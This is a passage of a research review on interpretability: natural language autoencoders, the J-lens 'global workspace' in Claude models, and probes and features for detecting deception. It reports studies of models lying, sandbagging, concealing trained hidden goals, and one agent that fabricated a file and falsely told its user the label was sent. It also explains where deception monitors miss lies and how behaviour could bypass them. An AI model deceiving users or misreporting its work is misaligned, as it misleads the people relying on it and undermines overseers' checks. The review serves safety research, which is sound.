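Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise readers to put more trust in broad themes, and in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, than in details. In their NLA for Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 24% of claims about details. They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but in Lek and colleagues' training runs on three smaller models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. It is not clear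 why the results differ.

False descriptions can score almost as well as true ones. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) had Claude write deliberately false descriptions for the first stage of training. The resulting NLA preserved 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an ordinary one. Only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly. An NLA that started from descriptions of the last token alone preserved 67%. A good score may therefore come mostly from information already visible in the text.

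Training did remove useless additions. When Zhang and Turner started an NLA on descriptions that all ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, since identical text could not help tell one activation from another. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reward requires only that descriptions tell activations apart. A description can do this without accurately describing what an activation contains, much as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing what is in it.

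The two copies could also develop a private code. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "cat" and "dog", and the reconstructor swapped them back. The score would not change, but the text would mislead every reader. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such swaps.

Evidence of private codes is limited so far. Paraphrasing the Claude NLAs' descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which is reassuring. However, some early runs that skipped the first stage of training produced garbled text while their scores rose. Denamganaï had a reconstructor from a different NLA read the descriptions. It did no worse than the original reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B, but the original did better on some tests for Gemma 3 12B, which suggests that the Gemma descriptions relied partly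 on private conventions.

A reader can therefore misjudge an NLA even when its words have their ordinary meanings. Denamganaï wrote a true account of each conversation and several false ones that differed in one or two details. A judge given the NLA's description could usually find the right conversation, but could hardly tell the true account from the false ones. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma at telling them apart, where 0% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. Given the conversation itself, the same judge scored at least 92%.

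Better rewards may help. Lek and colleagues point out that the usual reward can give no credit for true and useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best estimate is no more accurate than before. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions that help recover the activation from a noisy copy. The copy may make left more likely than right, so "horizontal" becomes useful. In three models, this kept most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims. Bazzani and Mossing instead rewarded true claims directly for the last 50 training steps, which made the descriptions more accurate. When they did so throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

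### What a missing description means

An NLA's text may leave out a concept even when people have a word for it. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran them again without the hint to check whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their tests improved during the first 100 steps of training, but two, on the methods behind mathematical answers and the periods of books, later got worse while reconstruction kept improving. They suspect that the verbaliser drops information that does little to improve the reconstruction score.

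Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model holds some information in a form it cannot put into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it. But this would be a limit on what the model can report. The trigger could be an ordinary phrase that people might describe easily.

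I don't think any of these studies has found a part that no description fits. The 20–40% of variance that NLAs lose could contain such parts, but it could equally contain named concepts that the verbaliser leaves out. A convincing case would need a part that clearly affects behaviour and whose activity no label predicts. Researchers could then adapt the AlphaZero test by showing people examples of when the part is active. If people learned to predict new cases, the part would represent a concept that has no name yet.

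## What still works when a model's verbalizable activity is suppressed?

When an NLA's description leaves out a concept, it is hard to tell whether the model can't put the concept into words or the NLA dropped it. Another approach is to find the part of a model's activity that is tied to words, suppress it, and see what the model can still do. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) did this, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the paper, a representation is verbalizable if the model could put it into words when asked, even if it isn't about to.

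### How the Jacobian lens works

A slight change to an activation in a middle layer can make the model more likely to write certain words, now or later. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at the same token and at later ones. For very small changes, the effect is proportional to the change, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian can describe it. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation per unit of change in one number of the middle activation.

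The Jacobian differs between prompts. In a question about legs, strengthening "spider" may make "eight" more likely, but only because of that question. To keep only the general tendencies, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over a thousand passages of 128 tokens, and over pairs of positions within each passage:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{passage},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

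Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final activation at the same or a later token. If a direction raises the score for "spider" by 1 in every passage, and the score for "eight" by 5 in one passage out of a thousand, the average increases are 1 and 0.005.

The last step uses the model's own output matrix $W_U$, which turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

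$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The norm function rescales the activation, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Sorting the probabilities gives a list of the words the activation most disposes the model to write. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ corresponds to one token and is a direction in the middle layer, called that token's J-lens vector.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and so assumes that middle layers represent words the same way as the last layer. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) compares it with the J-lens on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt about "the animal that spins webs". "Spiders" tops the J-lens list at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. The tuned lens, another method, learns to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer early and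 miss the steps before it.

### What J-space contains

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can together rebuild any activation. J-space is therefore limited to what a few of them can build:

$$x \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0,\quad |S| \le k$$

where $v_i$ is the J-lens vector of token $i$, and $k$ is usually 25 or less. The closest such combination is the activation's J-space component, and whatever is left over lies outside J-space. The researchers arrived at 25 by adding vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25.

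At that setting, the J-space component explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. Hugging Face cautions that this doesn't mean J-space has 10% of the dimensions or information. Variance depends on squared length, so a component with 10% of the variance is still nearly a third as long as the whole activation.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared J-space with SAE features to see what lies outside it. At most about 15% of features lined up with J-space, not counting those that promote the next token. Features far from J-space were mostly for syntax and bookkeeping, such as one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. The J-lens gives unrelated words for that feature, but an automatic labelling method described it clearly, so a feature outside J-space can still have a good name.

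### Swapping one concept for another

The researchers also edited J-space by measuring how strongly an activation contained two J-lens vectors and exchanging the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. When they swapped "spider" and "ant", Sonnet 4.5 answered that the animal that spins webs has six legs instead of eight. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fit the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

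To test whether any representation of the concept would work as well, the researchers built one from average activations, without using the J-lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, even though that part had only about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping only the remainder worked on 28%, and on only 6% when they stopped it from affecting J-space in later layers.

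The next experiment used eight short passages, including some in Spanish, that never name their own language. When "Spanish" was replaced by "French" on the tokens of the question, Sonnet 4.5 named the language as French. Its answer to a request for a famous author who wrote in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when told to continue the passage, the model kept writing fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when a French sentence interrupted the text. Across the passages, the swap almost always changed which language the model named and how it answered questions about that language, but hardly affected its ability to continue the text or detect an interruption.

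"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often in all four tasks, so a word's presence there doesn't show that the model is using it. The experiment also doesn't prove that J-space plays no part in writing Spanish, because the swap didn't alter the passage's own tokens, and the model could have identified the language from those.

### Why character counts stay outside until a task needs them

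The line-break task allows a similar comparison, with the swap applied at every token. The model always needs the number of characters in a line, but the instructions determine what it must do with that number. For one passage, the results were:

| Task | Numbers in the J-lens lists | Normal result | After swapping the forties for the sixties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line breaks in about the right place | No change |
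| State the count | At 20 tokens | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 tokens | F | S |

The pattern held across eleven passages. When the model only has to break lines, the count stays on the curve described earlier, and the J-lens doesn't detect it. The swap then has almost nothing to change, so its failure adds little evidence beyond the finding that the numbers are absent.

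Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that information enters J-space when many different processes might use it, depending on the context. Attention heads that detect a full line always use the count the same way, so they can use a specialised format. To find the first letter of "forty-six", the model presumably needs the count in a form that its knowledge of spelling can use. The researchers have not found the mechanism that converts the count from one form to the other.

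The same separation appears with grammar. A past-tense sentence moved a tense probe by six standard deviations, even after the researchers removed the probe's J-space part. The word "past" stayed far down the J-lens list, though it did appear when they asked the model when the events took place.

### Removing J-space

To suppress J-space more generally, the researchers found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token and layer, and removed the activation's component along each of them. They spared words that the intact model ranked among its ten likeliest next tokens, so that the model wouldn't fail just because it could no longer write the answer. They tried three strengths, which differed in the range of layers affected, on fourteen tasks:

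| Tasks | Result in Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical | At or near the normal score, even at the heaviest strength |
| Open-ended trivia, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
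| Two-step questions | From nearly perfect to near zero at the heaviest strength |
| School mathematics problems, with and without written working | Much less harm when the model wrote out its working |

The mathematics result makes sense if J-space stores intermediate results, because a model that has written a number down can read it back. On ordinary text, removing J-space changed the next-token predictions much less than on two-step questions. Where it did change them, the model still wrote fluently but lost track of context, such as the topic of a clinical paper. But removing more vectors or intervening on later layers tended to make open-ended answers incoherent.

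These results don't divide neatly into routine and deliberate tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve J-space. That fits the multiple-choice scores, but performance dropped sharply on open-ended trivia and on translation, even though language models get plenty of translation practice in training.

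The ablation method may explain some of this. J-lens vectors stand for words the model might write several tokens later, but the researchers spared only the vectors for likely next tokens. The ablation could therefore remove words the model would soon need for a translation or a sonnet, which would lower the score without any failure of reasoning.

Two narrower interventions avoid part of this problem. In the first, the researchers silenced the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best relay J-space content between tokens. The model could then report a concept they had inserted into its activations only 9% of the time, down from 54%. Its top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they silenced random heads.

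The second used sentences that hint at a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre. After "France" was removed from the early J-space layers, the model could still name the country. But when told to name a different country, it became about five times as likely to name France by mistake. Of the two tasks, only avoiding the obvious answer depended on this early representation.

### Outside assessments and a partial replication

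Anthropic also published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that specialised brain processes share a small amount of information through a common workspace. The theory is meant to explain consciousness, but Anthropic says its own results don't show whether Claude is conscious.

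Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels between J-space and the brain's workspace, in that both have limited capacity and are bypassed by routine work. They think the figure of 25 overstates J-space's capacity, because several words often describe one object or scene. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present across the J-space layers at once, and one or two in any single layer. They also point out that feedback loops sustain activity in the brain's workspace, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once per token.

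Another test of what survives uses sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, "violin" at the start always means "river" at the end, with a varying number of distracting words between them. In preliminary results, removing J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. Because the association is the same in both cases, the difference is harder to attribute to tasks requiring different kinds of answer.

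Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, agrees that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and regards J-space as a rough approximation to it. Nanda argues that a concept needs a standard direction if many parts of the model write and read it. If only one part produces a concept and only one other part reads it, the two can use their own format. This would explain why a count used only for line breaks stays outside J-space.

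Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 passages to compute the lens. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the tests involving several languages and typing errors also replicated. The poetry and arithmetic tests did not, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

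On two-step questions, the swaps had some effect, but swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. If "France" and "Paris" have closely related directions, replacing one partly replaces the other, so the experiment can't show that the model reasoned in two steps. Anthropic's team had checked for this in Claude and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. Nanda's list of replicated experiments doesn't include the Spanish test or the removal of J-space, so the evidence for what survives suppression comes mainly from Claude.

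*J-Lens*, a post about trying to replicate the method on GPT-2, reports more negative results. Even when fitted on 150 sequences, the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and it also did worse on a task that should have favoured it. GPT-2 is small and old, and it may not do enough reasoning between input and output to need much of a workspace.

### What the lens misses

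The J-lens can name a concept only if a single token stands for it. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". To avoid this limit, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 words, and derived a direction for each word from the model's activations just before the word. This "template lens" worked about as well for long words as for short ones, but it sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

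The representations that the J-lens can show depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does this mean". Nanda and colleagues found that this token and three similar ones often appeared in the J-lens lists for ambiguous sentences. Steering Qwen away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar representations, which the J-lens can't show because no single token names them.

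The lists are also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, either because the model has not yet formed concepts it could put into words or because the lens can't read them. One test that doesn't use the lens supports the first explanation. The researchers gave the model a blend of the embeddings for two countries. Early activations reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model, they represented one country or the other. The J-lens lists become readable at the same depth.

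However, better tools have recovered some concepts from the early layers, so the failure to find them was at least partly due to the lens. *R-lens* changes how errors propagate when the Jacobian is computed, which gives clearer lists in those layers and reveals some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses entirely.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey build on this with the J++ lens, described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster and combine these using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. They also filter out words that appear for no good reason. In tests they present as preliminary, the J++ lens showed intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. Its readings are still lists of single tokens.

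### Is the result built into the method?

The "under 10%" figure for the size of J-space depends on the choice of $k$ as well as on the model, since a large enough $k$ would put every activation in J-space. Removing ten vectors also doesn't remove everything verbalizable. Nanda expects each J-lens vector to capture only part of its concept, so some of the surviving abilities may depend on what remains.

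A more serious problem is circularity. The J-lens is used to find directions that affect what the model writes, so naturally they affect what it reports. More surprisingly, they also affect steps the model never writes down, such as "spider" in the question about legs. But a search that starts from the vocabulary can't find a second workspace unrelated to words. If a model reasoned deliberately in such a space, its reasoning would survive the removal of J-space and would look automatic.

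Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that independence from J-space could serve as a working definition of "automatic" in a language model. That definition makes it trivially true that automatic tasks survive suppression. The claim is informative only if someone can classify a task before testing it, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no general way to predict which computations will use J-space. The best evidence therefore comes from comparisons that keep the information the same and change only how the model uses it, as with the character counts.

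### Named results and unnamed steps

Even in deliberate reasoning, the J-lens shows results better than the operations that produce them. An attribution graph built from J-lens vectors for the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Sonnet 4.5 contained 21, 42 and 49, as well as "doubled". Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, which is correct for 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently took place outside J-space. Most of the influence on the output passed through unnamed parts of the graph.

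Routine skills are therefore harder to describe with the model's own words than deliberate reasoning, at least in Claude, though deliberate reasoning also depends on steps that people can't name with the J-lens. People can sometimes name the routine parts by other means, as they did with the character count, but they have to find those parts first. The J-lens has shown words such as "fake" while a model planted a made-up bug in a codebase, but Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could bypass J-space if training reinforced it enough to make it automatic.

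## How well do probes and features detect deception?

Because deception could bypass J-space, researchers also look for it more directly. They can train a probe on examples of honest and deceptive behaviour, or search a dictionary for features with labels like "deception". Both methods require correctly labelled examples, at least to test the detector.

### When is a false statement a lie?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that good examples of deception are scarce. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. To meet that definition, a model that says something false must also believe it is false and aim to mislead, and researchers have to infer both from its behaviour.

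Sometimes deceptive behaviour is closer to a reflex, like an opossum playing dead when threatened, than to a poker player's bluff, which depends on what the opponent will conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably resembles the opossum. It is harder to classify a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained in 2025 to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. To find out, researchers would have to vary what they tell the model about its reader and see whether its behaviour changes.

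Other apparent examples of deception may be fiction. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether classified documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that they were, and its answer included stage directions about snapping to attention. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told the model that it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. The model may have been writing a character's lines without deceiving anyone, as a novelist does when writing dialogue for a liar.

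A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers gave Gemini a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) stating that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect. If Gemini really believed it was Qwen, it was mistaken but not lying when it said so.

Two shortcuts help only partly. Researchers can try to detect known falsehoods regardless of intent, which makes examples easier to produce, but they still have to establish what the model believes. They can also take their labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This works for current models, which usually have to write down a complicated plan to carry it out. However, a detector tested only on deception that appears in written reasoning may miss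 other deception.

A probe might still work on strategic deception, but nobody can show this without examples they are confident about. Most existing studies test something slightly different, such as instructed lies, false reports or kept secrets.

### A probe trained on instructions to lie

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each training example combined a simple factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers supplied the same statements under both instructions and ignored the last five tokens of each, so an example might stop at "The blue whale is the". The probe therefore couldn't rely on whether the statement was true, and had to use whatever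 the instruction had changed in the activations.

They then tested the probe on quite different behaviour. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an illegal tip and later has to explain the trade to its boss. In another, the model sandbags, or does badly on a test on purpose. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests like these. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the team also tried probes built from SAE features and from differences between average activations. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, was best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated text.

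The headline recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate depended on an apparent mistake. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute could reproduce the figure only by copying a discrepancy between the published code and the described method. The code set the threshold for flagging deception using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the threshold set as described, recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1% of non-deceptive responses.

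Parrack and colleagues later found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. A probe can also generalise for the wrong reason. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, and the probe may have learned to recognise the template. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. Several of what their developers call deception probes were in effect trained on examples of lying.

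### Features labelled "deception"

An SAE needs no labelled lies for training, so its features avoid some of these problems if their labels are right. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested such features in a scenario based on the party game Secret Hitler. An invented transcript places the model in the sixth round as the secret leader of the Fascist team. The other players demand to know its team, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models tested lied at least once. Most had only 2 to 30 trials each, so their rates of lying can't be compared. Bluffing is part of such games, so this is a clear case of the role-play problem.

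The researchers then checked features from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, on examples of these lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the examples. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. On Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related features up and down, but the model kept lying about its team. They could stop it from mentioning bananas by adjusting features for bananas, so the steering tool itself worked.

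A feature can respond to stories about betrayal without playing any part in the model's own lies, so even an accurate label may not help detect those lies. The result, which DeLeeuw and colleagues call preliminary, is therefore stronger evidence against relying on labels than against the features themselves.

Unlabelled features did better in the team's second experiment, although it isn't clear what those features detected. The team gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading. The overall pattern of feature activity separated the responses in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. But the features that differed most between the two groups were for securities regulation, financial transactions, quantities in structured data and code for executing trades. They may have detected only that the model was trading, and making an illegal trade is different from lying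 about it.

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) had more success with steering in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, but on a much simpler behaviour. In 100 prompts, they gave Qwen3 4B a secret string, such as "xhf2l1jk", told it to keep the string hidden, and then asked for it. They counted the response as deceptive if the model withheld the string. Starting from words like "hidden", they followed the arrows in attribution graphs and kept 112 features that could reverse the model's response when steered.

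Ten of these features each appeared in 55–95% of the prompts and formed a connected cluster. The two that most influenced the others were labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information". Suppressing all ten made the model reveal the string every time it would otherwise have withheld it. Suppressing just those two had the same effect, while suppressing other pairs from the cluster made the model reveal the string 45.8% of the time on average.

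Strengthening the ten features worked much less well. The model then withheld the string on only 21% of the prompts where it had revealed it, and revealed it on half of those where it had withheld it. The second result suggests that the features don't simply increase deception. Withholding the string is also barely deceptive, because the model is following an instruction to keep a secret and needn't give anyone a false belief.

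A feature or probe that detects deception well may not help prevent it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that when researchers trained probes on both kinds of deception and then steered the model, how well the probes detected deception did not match how well steering controlled it.

### Matching the probe to the lie

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out what makes them work. They varied the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer, and the tokens that the probe reads. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

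They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the lie is about. This may be right, but the training examples contain the same statements under both instructions, so a probe can learn only from the effects of the instruction. These could include a tone or role that the instruction suggests, as well as any intention.

The team then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. For each dataset, they compared the generic honest-or-deceptive probe with the best of the specialised ones. Five of the datasets show how much the gain varied:

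| Test | AUROC of generic probe | AUROC of best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (explicit instructions to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

On the known-facts test, the generic probe did worse than guessing because it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asks about software problems with the 737 MAX. The generic probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

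The specialised scores are upper limits, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. The best single probe chosen in advance averaged only 0.721. For a fairer test, they generated new data for each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe was among the top three for 8 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the generic probe for 12. Knowing the type in advance seems to help, but not reliably.

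Probes trained on data from the test sets did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Some may have used accidental differences between the honest and deceptive examples. Still, the generic probe learned a direction that doesn't carry over to other datasets, so its low scores don't mean that the activations lack the relevant information.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for directions that do carry over to new tests. A probe trained on role-play scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.706 on reports to the boss after insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then described the activations using 100 principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most, and built up a small set by repeatedly adding the one that most improved the score on the new test. With about 15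 components, a probe still trained only on role-play scored 0.929 and 0.832.

Choosing components this way requires labelled examples of the deception, so an auditor couldn't do it for an unknown kind. The researchers therefore also had a language model read the role-play examples at the two ends of each component, describe the contrast between them, and rate how widely it would apply. Using the 19 highest-rated components raised the insider-trading score to 0.881, but the sandbagging score only to 0.662. For insider trading at least, the directions that a language model could describe in general terms were also good at detecting a new kind of lie.

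### How many alarms would be real?

A detector can have an excellent AUROC and still be hard to use in practice. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AgentDecept*, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks with simulated email, shopping and music accounts. Each task includes a source of pressure, such as an order from an authority or a corrupted file. One agent couldn't forward a shipping label because the file was unreadable, so it wrote its own text file, gave it the original name, emailed it, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

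A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done. It judged almost 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive and none of Claude Opus 5's. The benchmark defines deception as a materially misleading report, without any claim about intent, which avoids part of the label problem.

The researchers couldn't read Gemini's activations, so they replayed its transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained probes on that model's activations. These probes can detect only signs of deception that appear in the transcript. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on a test set with 37 deceptive runs, but it caught only 21 of them (56.8%) at a 2% false-positive rate and 7 (18.9%) at 1%. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, including many that would produce far too many false alarms.

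The number of false alarms matters even more when deception is rare. Suppose that one run in 10,000 is deceptive, and that the detector catches 56.8% of deceptive runs and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.568 \times 0.0001}{0.568 \times 0.0001 + 0.02 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0028$$

or about 0.3%. For a million runs, 100 of them deceptive, the three thresholds that the researchers reported would give:

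| False-positive rate | Deceptive runs caught | Honest runs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 9,999 | 0.19% |
| 2% | 57 | 19,998 | 0.28% |
| 5% | 100 | 49,995 | 0.20% |

The strictest threshold doesn't help, because it halves the false alarms but also removes two thirds of the real ones. For half the alarms to be real at 56.8% recall, the detector could flag only about one in 17,600 honest runs.

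This calculation is a simplification, because Zhang and colleagues measured recall per run but false alarms per turn, and the runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, about 28% of honest runs would contain at least one, and only about one in 4,900 flagged runs would be deceptive. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so the proportion should fall between one in 4,900 and the simpler calculation's one in 350.

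The one-in-10,000 rate is also only an assumption. In the test set, where 37 of 332 runs were deceptive, about 78% of alarms would be real by the same calculation. Even at the one-in-10,000 rate, an alarm raises the chance that a run is deceptive from 0.01% to about 0.3%. A probe that takes little compute could therefore be useful for choosing which runs to put through a more demanding check, but its alarm alone would not be enough to conclude that a model was deceptive.

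### Models trained to lie

A model might learn to lie during training, without any instruction in the prompt. Cooney and colleagues studied this by training 13 models, based on two versions of Qwen, to hide something. One treats every user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

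Earlier test models of this kind may not have been lying, since a model can learn to give a false answer without holding a contrary belief. The researchers therefore kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. For some models, they also checked that the belief affected answers to unfamiliar questions.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. A probe built with Apollo's method scored 0.85 when the underlying models lied because of a prompt, but 0.52 on the models trained to lie. Another probe, which reads the activation as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had used that reasoning to select the lies.

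Part of the problem was the threshold, which the team had set on ordinary chat. The Apollo-style probe's AUROC fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not. The unfamiliar kind of lie also contributed. When the team prompted an ordinary model to keep the gender secret, the Apollo-style probe did no better than guessing. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 there, so training seems to account for that probe's decline.

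Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on the same kind of model in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including games, pressure to lie, and false reports of tool results. Each false statement contradicts either something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the researchers could label most of them without working out what a particular model believes. They also tried larger probes that combine several layers and many tokens.

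The probes were tested on eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues. With the written reasoning removed, the probes had to distinguish these false denials from honest denials of goals the model didn't have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hide the user's gender, and only 0.63 for the remaining model, which deliberately does badly at mathematics when the questions are in English.

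Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the mathematics model may not believe it has this goal when it is only asked about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the deliberate mistakes. However, the example also makes the denial contradict the transcript, which is what the probes learned to detect. The team had also kept only denials whose reasoning a monitor had flagged as lying. This counts somewhat against their explanation, although a model could have learned to write such reasoning by rote. The low score without the example could therefore mean that the probe missed a lie or that the model was not lying.

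Another result supports the idea that a model's belief can depend on context. The team trained one model to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only to users that the system prompt described as enterprise customers. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to those customers, but only 2% of the same denials when the system prompt described the user as a free customer. If the model takes on a persona with no hidden goal for free customers, an auditor who asks in that setting would get a denial that looks honest in both the text and the activations.

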